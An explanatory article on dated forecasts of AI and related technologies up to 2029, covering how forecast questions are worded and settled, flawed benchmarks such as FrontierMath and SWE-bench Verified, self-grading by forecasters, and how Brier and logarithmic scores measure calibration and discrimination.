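# Expert forecasts of AI and related technologies to 2029, and how well they are calibrated

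## What a dated technology forecast is and who makes them

A dated forecast is a claim that a specific event will or will not happen by a specific date, with or without a probability. Scientists, company heads, tournament forecasters and bloggers make such claims about AI, robots, spaceflight and medicine, and many of their dates fall in or before 2029.

In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for each country's best school-age mathematicians. Both systems scored 35 out of 42 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*; Willison, 2025). In 2022, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts, who know the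 subject but need no forecasting record, had given it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*).

In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no robot able to help an old person out of bed, into the bath and onto the toilet would arrive before 2028. In mid-2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet given a solid, repeatable demonstration of even one of these tasks. He now thinks such a robot will arrive much later than 2028.

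The two cases involve different kinds of event. The Olympiad result was a capability, meaning that a system did something in a test. The care robot would be a deployment, meaning regular use in ordinary bathrooms, outside staged demonstrations. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add a third stage, when the effects show up in productivity or jobs, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and human researchers checked. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

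### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest form gives only a date. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, in a statement quoted by Sarma and colleagues. Taken strictly, the forecast is wrong if the systems first appear in the summer of 2027, but it could also be a best guess with an unstated margin of error. Because it gives no probability, readers can't tell whether the company was nearly certain or thought the forecast about as likely to be wrong as right.

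"No earlier than" and "by" are stricter, but each limits the date in only one direction. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" fails as soon as the event happens before 2028. If 2028 begins without the event, the forecast is correct, even if the event never happens. A forecast of "by 2031" is correct as soon as the event happens, however early, and fails only if 2031 ends without it.

Brooks uses both forms, sometimes together. He predicted that a major city would close a sizeable area to human drivers no earlier than 2027 and by 2031, so the prediction fails if the closure comes too early or too late. He also labels some predictions "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. A "no earlier than" date can be far too optimistic without making the prediction wrong. Brooks now thinks his Mars dates, 2032 for people using cargo landed there in advance and 2036 for a permanent colony,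 were wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark both predictions as not wrong. The later predictions in Brooks, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, cover only the period to January 1, 2036.

Forecasters can express how sure they are by giving the probability that something will happen by a fixed date, from 0% (certain not to happen) to 100% (certain to happen). In the 2022 tournament behind the Olympiad figures, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the superforecasters' answer as 1% and the domain experts' as 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, that won't by itself show the 9% was wrong, because a forecaster who gives events a 9% chance expects about nine in a hundred of them to happen.

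Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about seven times in ten. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) instructs the language models it tests to aim for both, and calls discrimination "resolution".

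A forecaster who gives a median year with a range starts from fixed probabilities and supplies the dates, instead of giving a probability for a fixed date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey that asked the institute's standing panel when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert (the middle answer when all the experts' answers are put in order) gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. These dates are the median and the 5th percentile of the forecast. A median of 2032 means even odds that the event won't have happened by the end of that year, though people often report it as "experts expect it in 2032".

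Forecasters can also attach probabilities to quantities. The panel's median expert put a 25% chance on top AI companies being worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and another 25% on $21 million or more. A forecaster who gives such a range expects the result to fall outside it half the time, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecast was poor. Many AI forecasts of this kind are about scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. MMLU, for instance, tests knowledge across 57 subjects.

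However, some percentages in forecasts are predicted quantities rather than probabilities. Another question asked the same panel what share of its members would, in December 2030, choose each of several descriptions of AI progress as the closest to reality. Someone who answers 30% is predicting a share of the vote, without stating how confident they are in that prediction.

A full probability distribution over years is the most specific kind of forecast, because it assigns a probability to every period and to "never". Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance by the end of 2029, 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045, with the other 50% on later or never. A second forecaster with the same median of 2045 might give only a 1% chance by the end of 2029, and that difference matters to anyone planning for 2029. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020, an influential model of AI timelines,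 had a median of about 2050, but Sarma and colleagues note that it also put substantial probability on the 2030s and 2040s.

### Who makes the forecasts, and what a miss costs them

Surveys of AI researchers ask many people for a probability or a date and report the median answer along with the spread around it. The respondents know the technology first-hand. A bad guess is unlikely to hurt anyone's reputation, because readers seldom see individual answers. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would bias the results.

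In a standing panel, the same people answer questions repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. Its participants include computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and gave written reasons for their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They have more at stake than people who answer once, because the institute intends to identify the most accurate panellists and examine their beliefs about other topics.

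Superforecasters are generalists who earn the name through measured accuracy. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of a self-selected group of volunteers. They often start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before, and then adjust for what is different about the case at hand. If three of twenty comparable products reached the market on their announced date, the starting point for the next one is 15%.

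Money has played a small part in motivating forecasters. In the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, where the Good Judgment Project became known, forecasters received $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes the other reward as status, through leaderboards of the top 20. The risk of losing rank seems to motivate superforecasters enough on questions that are resolved within about a year.

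Forecasters have less incentive to be accurate on longer-range questions. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy. It brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On some questions, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, it also rewarded participants for predicting what their peers would say. Organisers can pay that reward immediately, but it gives forecasters a reason to study their peers' opinions as well as the question itself.

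Almost anyone can take part in prediction markets and platforms. In a market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a forecast of roughly 30%. Traders lose money if they are wrong. Platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities directly, score each user, deducting points for wrong forecasts, and combine the answers. One of Metaculus's combined forecasts takes past performance into account and then "extremises" the result, moving it away from 50% to make up for known human biases. Sarma and colleagues see two weaknesses in markets on distant events: traders' money is tied up until the question settles, and a rich trader with a stake in AI companies can move the price in a thinly traded market to influence how people talk about AI.

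Modellers calculate their forecasts from other quantities. Some models estimate how much computation human-level AI would need and project when that much will be available. Others extend a measured trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. According to Sarma and colleagues, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 put it at nearly five hours. A 40-hour working week is then three doublings away, and nearly all the modeller's judgement goes into choosing the doubling time. Seven months gives a date of about September 2027, and four months gives the end of 2026.

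Modellers risk their reputations because others can criticise their assumptions. That risk depends on someone doing so, however, and Sarma and colleagues found that single teams or individuals typically produce the influential models and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results.

Company leaders name dates in essays, interviews and letters to governments, and seldom show how they got them. They can see unreleased systems, which gives their forecasts some weight. Their companies' spending is also a kind of forecast. Sarma and colleagues, using figures from 2025, put the AI infrastructure investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year and call it "skin in the game". They then discount this evidence, and they are right to. The firms that spend the most are often the ones that name the nearest dates, so the spending does not independently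 confirm the dates, and a firm may invest only because it fears a rival will get there first. A near date also helps a company raise money and hire. A company loses money when a product is late, but it is much less clear that it does when a prediction is wrong.

Individual commentators mostly work from reading, experience and argument. Brooks is unusual among them because he published a dated list of forecasts and has graded it every year since. This makes his misses public, a risk that commentators who never give dates avoid. However, he does the grading himself, and he runs a robotics company, so he has a commercial interest in the field he is judging.

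### Why 2029

As of October 2026, the end of 2029 is a little over three years away, soon enough for most of the people now making forecasts to see the results. Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, reviews a survey that covered a single year. But one year is a short time for a robot or a drug to get from the laboratory into use, and nobody can use the outcome of a forecast for 2050 to correct their judgement this decade.

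Many forecasts of the past decade also cluster around 2029. In 2018, Brooks chose 2028 as the earliest date for several robot products. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who put newer data into Cotra's model get central estimates of around 2030. They also reported early in 2026 that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years, or between 2027 and 2030. The next batch of XPT questions, including the one about Bostrom, settles in 2030.

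## How a forecast question is written and settled

Two honest people could disagree about whether "AGI by 2029" had come true, and even about which day to check. To prevent this, forecasters write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. With good criteria, people who disagree about AI still reach the same verdict. Good criteria specify the event, the threshold it must reach, the date, and the person, document or dataset that will provide the answer (the "source of truth"). They also explain how to judge partial or disputed cases.

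### Writing out "AGI by 2029"

The date is the easiest part of a forecast question to specify. "By 2029" could mean by the start or the end of that year, so the question writer writes "by 31 December 2029". The event is harder to define, because a laboratory might run AGI privately, demonstrate it to journalists or sell it. The writer requires the system to be on sale, because outsiders can check that.

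The threshold is harder to set, because under a loose one some people would say the event has already happened. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article in the Romanian outlet Playtech, reports that 22.3% of them thought such a system already existed. The sample is small, but the result shows that the definition leaves room for dispute.

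The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a stricter definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and running it may cost at most five times as much as human labour. The benchmark is human performance in 2025, so it does not rise if workers later improve.

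Nobody publishes a table that compares AI with people in every occupation, so the writer has to appoint a judge. The institute's answer is a vote of its own expert panel, LEAP. With that choice and a few rules for awkward cases, the finished question might read:

> Will more than half of the panel members who vote in January 2030 agree that, on or before 31 December 2029, a company was selling an AI system that met the definition above? The system counts even if the company later withdrew it. If fewer than half the members vote, the organiser will annul the question (cancel it without scoring anyone).

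A small change to the threshold can reverse the result. A footnote to the institute's article defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". If in November 2029 a company sells a cheap system that beats nine in ten professionals at everything, but the best people in each field still beat it at most tasks, the answer is "yes" under the first definition and "no" under the footnote's. If the system instead beats the best people at 95% of tasks but costs twenty times as much as they do, the answers are reversed, because the first definition has a cost limit. Both definitions are reasonable, and a forecast using either could be reported as "AGI by 2029".

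Writing such questions in bulk produces many that have to be discarded. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models with web access to write them. The models turned 2,500 news articles and company analyses into 14,073 rough questions, which were generally clear but too imprecise to settle objectively. Other models added resolution criteria and checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an automated judge could settle it. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. Human forecasters reviewed 149 of these and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

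A clear question can also fail because the data needed to settle it aren't available. When an expert settled 100 of the questions by hand, three needed annulling. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the permitted sources didn't publish the required figures. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, against about 8% historically on Metaculus, and they claim to have done better than the human-run platform. Three cases are weak support for that claim, and the team's own margin of error runs from about 1% to just over 8%.

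The automated judge made four mistakes on the same 100 questions. It consisted of three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to resolve disagreements. On their own, the Gemini copies would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to rely on search-result snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

### Two wordings, 56 years apart

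The largest known effect of wording on AI forecasts comes from the AI Impacts surveys of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the two definitions used in the 2023 round. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include an instruction to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

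In the December 2024 round, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2042 and, for all occupations, in 2098. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports these figures from an analysis of 1,580 researchers. Those researchers probably read definitions close to the 2023 ones, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey rounds as very similar.

It is strange that the forecast date for full automation is later than the one for HLMI. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in every earlier round and say they don't know what causes it. They note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupations question first estimated dates for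 truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of such a job may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

The form of the answer also matters. Half of the respondents in 2023 gave the years in which they expected the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance of the event within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. The survey assigned people to the two forms at random, so the form probably caused the difference.

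One response is to pool the answers, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this. It combines the HLMI and full-automation answers as if they were about a single event, and gets a 50% chance that it happens by 2073. This treats the disagreement as part of the uncertainty, which is sensible if the respondents had the same event in mind, but otherwise 2073 is not a forecast for either event.

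Neither question would be easy to settle. For the survey's individual tasks, such as folding laundry, "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. A judge would have to decide whether a laboratory could have built a system that it didn't build. This definition is acceptable for collecting opinions, but it makes the answers hard to score.

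### When the product or the test changes

Criteria written years ahead describe the product the writer imagines, which may differ from the one that arrives. Suppose a question asks whether driverless taxis will carry paying passengers in ten US cities by the end of 2029. The taxis may have an empty driver's seat but rely on a worker in a distant office to tell them how to get round a blocked lane. They would count if the criteria require only that nobody in the car can drive it, but not if the criteria require that no human helps with the driving.

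A question writer who anticipates this problem can allow remote workers to advise the car but not steer it, or can limit how often they step in. The judge can only apply a limit if the operator publishes how often remote workers step in. The right choice depends on what the forecast is for. A passenger may only care whether the driver's seat is empty, while an economist studying drivers' jobs needs to know how many cars each remote worker looks after.

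Sarma and colleagues warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning top scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates the best systems. Models may also have been trained on the test problems, which would inflate their scores.

A test can also turn out to contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents a corrected version of a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. Tier 4, the hardest tier, had 50 problems at launch and now has 43. A forecast that AI will solve 40 of them means a score of 80% on the original set but 93% on the corrected one. If the forecaster wrote only "FrontierMath Tier 4", a judge has to guess which set they meant.

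SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix faults in real software, has a more serious problem because some of its checks reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the test. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems and 16% of the whole test, had this fault. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A forecast of "95% by the end of 2027" is therefore partly a forecast of whether a model will reproduce the answers that the faulty checks accept.

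When a question depends on a test that may be revised, the writer can tie the question to the version that exists on the day of writing, but someone must then keep running an outdated test with known errors. Using the newest version avoids this, but the test's difficulty may change after people have made their forecasts. Annulling the question is fair to everyone but wastes their work. Naming a version, with a fallback if its owner withdraws it, at least lets forecasters know the risk before they answer.

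### When only some of the conditions come true

Joining two conditions with "or" makes a forecast easier to satisfy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asks about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, so an event that did $100 billion in damage but killed nobody would count. Forecasts that use "and" are harder to settle, because a judge who has seen half of a prediction come true may not want to call it wrong.

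The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, shows how much the scoring of partly correct predictions can matter. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the team grades in the following edition as hits, partials or misses. A partial was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The 2025 predictions included 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. Their success rate is 20% if only hits count and 45% if partials earn half a point, as in one of the two rates the team publishes. The choice made less difference in earlier years, when only 8 of 59 predictions were partials.

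One of the five predictions was that Donald Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. According to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), he signed an order in December that put pressure on state laws through litigation and funding, but the team found no matching Supreme Court decision. If a forecaster had thought the order 60% likely, and a ruling against it within the year 5% likely once it existed, the whole prediction would have had a 3% chance. Half a point is generous, because the part that came true was the easier one to predict. Splitting the prediction into two questions would have recorded a success on the order and a failure on the ruling, with no need for a partial grade.

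The State of AI Report's new list of predictions includes one that reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The report describes its predictions as having a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but this one doesn't define AGI and so has no threshold. Its deadline is also uncertain because the team plans to assess the list during 2027, possibly before the year ends. Unless the team publishes a definition first, it will have to choose one when it already knows what AI can do. An outsider could quickly check another prediction on the list, that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents.

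### Asking what a future panel will say

When no dataset exists, a forecaster can predict what a named group of people will say later. This makes forecasts on a vague subject possible to score, but the forecaster must also predict the group's judgement. In 2025 this confused even the organisers of LEAP.

The panel's first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The survey asked panellists to predict what share of the vote each scenario would get in December 2030, when the panel will choose the one that best matches reality. The experts' average prediction for "rapid" was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report presented this predicted vote share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

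An expert's best forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she believes that rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is her best answer if the organisers score by squared error, as LEAP did. If they scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely.

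An outside reader noticed the mistake in November 2025 and pointed it out in a public forum. A second critic worked through the mathematics and raised the problem with the institute. By early December the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, which now give 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The 23% is probably still a mixture of predicted votes and probabilities, because one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

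The outside reader also objected to the choice of scenarios. The slow scenario had the least progress, but even it included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, so panellists who expected almost no progress had to count that outcome as "slow". One of the report's researchers defended this as what "best match" means, but agreed that the institute should have used those words when it presented the results.

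The institute's researchers also defended the use of a future vote because they need outcomes they can score, and a whole panel is harder to sway than one stubborn expert. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but they don't rule out asking other questions too. The second critic suggested also asking people for their own probability of each scenario, though nobody can score that answer objectively.

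In its 2026 question on AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This wording is clearer because a majority either agrees or doesn't, and a percentage given as an answer can only mean a probability. However, the forecasters also vote, so they will help decide whether their own forecasts were right.

### Grading one's own forecasts, and grading early

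Many published forecasts go ungraded unless the forecasters grade them. Grading is slow. The expert who checked Bosse and colleagues' questions took an average of 13 minutes on each, even with help from AI. Forecasters also know what they meant, and some, like Brooks, have graded their own forecasts for years. But they want to have been right, and loose wording lets them interpret their forecasts in their own favor.

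In 2021, for example, the State of AI Report predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy of the time with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A year later the team counted this as a hit, citing a Google model that scored 89.53% with 475 million parameters, against the earlier record of 90.88% with 2.44 billion. Because the model fell short on accuracy and was only about five times smaller, the prediction should count as a partial at best under the team's own definitions.

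The team also promises never to edit a prediction after publishing it. However, its scorecard lists a 2023 prediction that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a maker of specialised chips, with a note that the 2024 edition broadened it to this wording. The team counts the prediction as a hit because large companies were designing their own chips and OpenAI's head was reportedly raising huge sums.

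Sceptics can also judge their own forecasts. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Gary Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He also judges that AI agents "didn't turn out to be reliable", which is hard to check without an agreed failure rate.

Sometimes people dispute what the forecast was. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compares the forecast with actual progress in the length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on its published graph, which contained an error. The published path should decide the grade, because readers saw it and may have acted on it. The other figure helps to show whether the model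 was sound, so the group was right to give both.

In a discussion of the grades, a reader asked the AI Futures Project when two of the scenario's fictional AI systems were supposed to appear, because the website and circulating graphs seemed to give different dates. A dated copy of the forecast, with any later changes listed beside it, would settle most arguments of this kind. Publishing the reasons for each grade also helps. Readers can see that the hit for the image-recognition model was generous only because the team published the figures. For disputed cases, the forecaster can name an outside judge in advance, preferably someone with no stake in the result who doesn't know what probabilities people gave.

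Forecasters and their readers often want to settle a question before its date, and they can if the event has plainly happened. LEAP asked for the best accuracy that any AI system would reach by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and the median expert forecast was 33%. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but the Forecasting Research Institute could already say that the answer would be at least 33%, because lower scores on later sets would not replace the best one.

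A question can settle as "yes" before its deadline, but only once the event has fully happened. A claimed mathematical proof, such as OpenAI's for the Navier–Stokes problem, has to survive checking first. Settling a question as "no" early is rarely safe, because the event could still happen before the deadline. The State of AI Report gave a grade of "partial" to a prediction that opposition to data centres would spread across the US and sway certain elections in 2026. It did this before the November vote, when nobody could know the effect on those elections, so the accurate grade was "open".

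Early settlement can also distort a forecaster's record. Suppose someone gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and 30 of them happen by then, so the calibration is perfect. If 15 have happened by the end of 2027 and the judge settles only those, every settled event in the record will have come true, and the forecaster's 30% estimates will look far too low. The judge can announce each "yes" when it happens, but should leave it out of the calibration figures until every question with the same deadline has closed.

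The opposite problem arises when a predicted event happens after the deadline. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It didn't, and the report's team graded the prediction a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls, but the team didn't change the grade.

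## How forecasts are scored and calibration is measured

After a judge settles a question, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. For yes-or-no questions the usual rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happened and 0.7² = 0.49 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all their questions. Some authors put a minus sign in front so that higher is better, and others add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

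### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

The error is squared because scoring by plain distance from the outcome rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Under plain distance, she expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she says 70%, but only 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does best by claiming a certainty she doesn't feel. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that for any belief other than 50%, the best answer under plain distance is either 0% or 100%.

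Squaring removes that temptation. Let q be the probability she believes and p the one she states. She expects the event to happen with probability q, at a cost of (1 − p)², and otherwise to pay p². Her expected score is

> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only her stated probability p, which appears only in (p − q)². That term is zero when p equals her true belief q and positive otherwise, so stating her true belief gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property "strictly proper". Her expected score is then the remaining term, q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for a belief of 70%. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, contrasts this kind of scoring with trading profit, which a trader can raise by betting heavily on near-certain events without forecasting any better.

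A badly designed prize can again tempt forecasters to misreport their probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the football prediction tournaments run by the mathematics department at York. Players just behind the leader near the end have a reason to exaggerate their probabilities, because only a lucky surprise will move them up. MacKay was leading in 2010 with a few games to go, and protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. His remedy is to collect all the forecasts in advance. Any leaderboard that rewards only the top places has the same weakness.

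### What a confident miss costs

The logarithmic score is the main alternative. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so 80% on an event that happens scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22. It is also strictly proper, and lower is again better. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is very sure and wrong:

| Stated probability of an event that did not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
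|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, raising a forecast from 99% to 100% adds only 0.02 to the penalty for being wrong. Under the logarithmic score, it makes the penalty infinite, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however many later forecasts succeed. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. His department switched to logarithmic scores after 2014, and some players who forecast with complete certainty towards the end finished with infinitely bad scores. An organiser can prevent this by forbidding answers of 0% and 100%.

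The choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. The superforecasters gave the Mathematical Olympiad result a 2.3% probability, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores, 0.95 and 0.84, look similarly bad, but their logarithmic scores, 3.77 and 2.45, are much further apart. If a planner would prepare differently for a 0.1% risk and a 1% risk, the logarithmic score is better for judging whose small probabilities to trust. The Brier score is safer for a long list of ordinary questions, where one careless answer shouldn't decide the ranking.

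With three or more possible outcomes, scoring rules can disagree about which forecaster did better. In an example from MacKay, one person gives a football team a 50% chance to win, 30% to draw and 20% to lose, while another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If the team wins, the second person gave the higher probability to what happened but gets the worse Brier score, 0.20 against 0.19 on MacKay's scale, because of the large squared error on the draw. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so it ranks the second person higher.

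### Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score mixes two qualities, calibration and discrimination, with the difficulty of the questions. To separate them, put all the forecasts with the same stated probability p into one group, and let q now stand for the share of that group's events that happened. Let m be the share that happened across all the questions. Then

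> Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average of (p − q)² over all the forecasts, and discrimination is the average of (q − m)². Uncertainty is m(1 − m), which depends only on the questions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that the average score within each group is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and that averaging q(1 − q) across the groups gives m(1 − m) minus the average of (q − m)². The overall average score is therefore calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Many papers call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better.

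Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same ten events, five of which happen. Forecaster A gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. Forecaster B gives 50% to every event. Forecaster C divides the events into the same two groups as A but gives them 95% and 5%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
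|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C (95% and 5%) | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

A's score is the average of eight questions at 0.04 and two at 0.64. B is perfectly calibrated but useless, like someone who gives the same chance of rain every morning. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that only a constant forecast at the overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination. C separates the questions as well as A does, but its score is 0.0225 higher because C is overconfident, saying 95% where 80% would have been right.

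C is still far more useful than B. Anyone who knows C's record can read "95%" as "80%" and recover A's forecasts, but no correction can extract information from B's. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful when its discrimination exceeds its calibration error, and C easily meets that standard. C would meet it even with forecasts of 100% and 0%, which would give a Brier score of 0.20. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors more heavily. With forecasts of 99% and 1%, C would average 0.93, worse than B's 0.69.

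### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve plots a forecaster's stated probabilities on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened at each probability on the vertical axis. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. C's two points would be at 95% across and 80% up, which is below the diagonal, and at 5% across and 20% up, which is above it. This is the usual pattern of overconfidence.

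Forecasters use many different probabilities, so the analyst has to combine neighbouring ones into bins, such as 20% to 30%. The calibration curve can depend heavily on the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the same 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and the three curves looked drastically different.

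One method uses the data to set the bins. It assumes that events with higher stated probabilities should happen at least as often as events with lower ones, and it merges neighbouring groups wherever the outcomes don't fit that assumption. For example, if two of four events forecast at 30% happened, but only one of four forecast at 40%, it pools them into one group in which three of eight happened. When the method was applied to a leading European weather model's forecasts for Niamey, probabilities from about 17% to 38% all corresponded to rain on roughly one day in eight.

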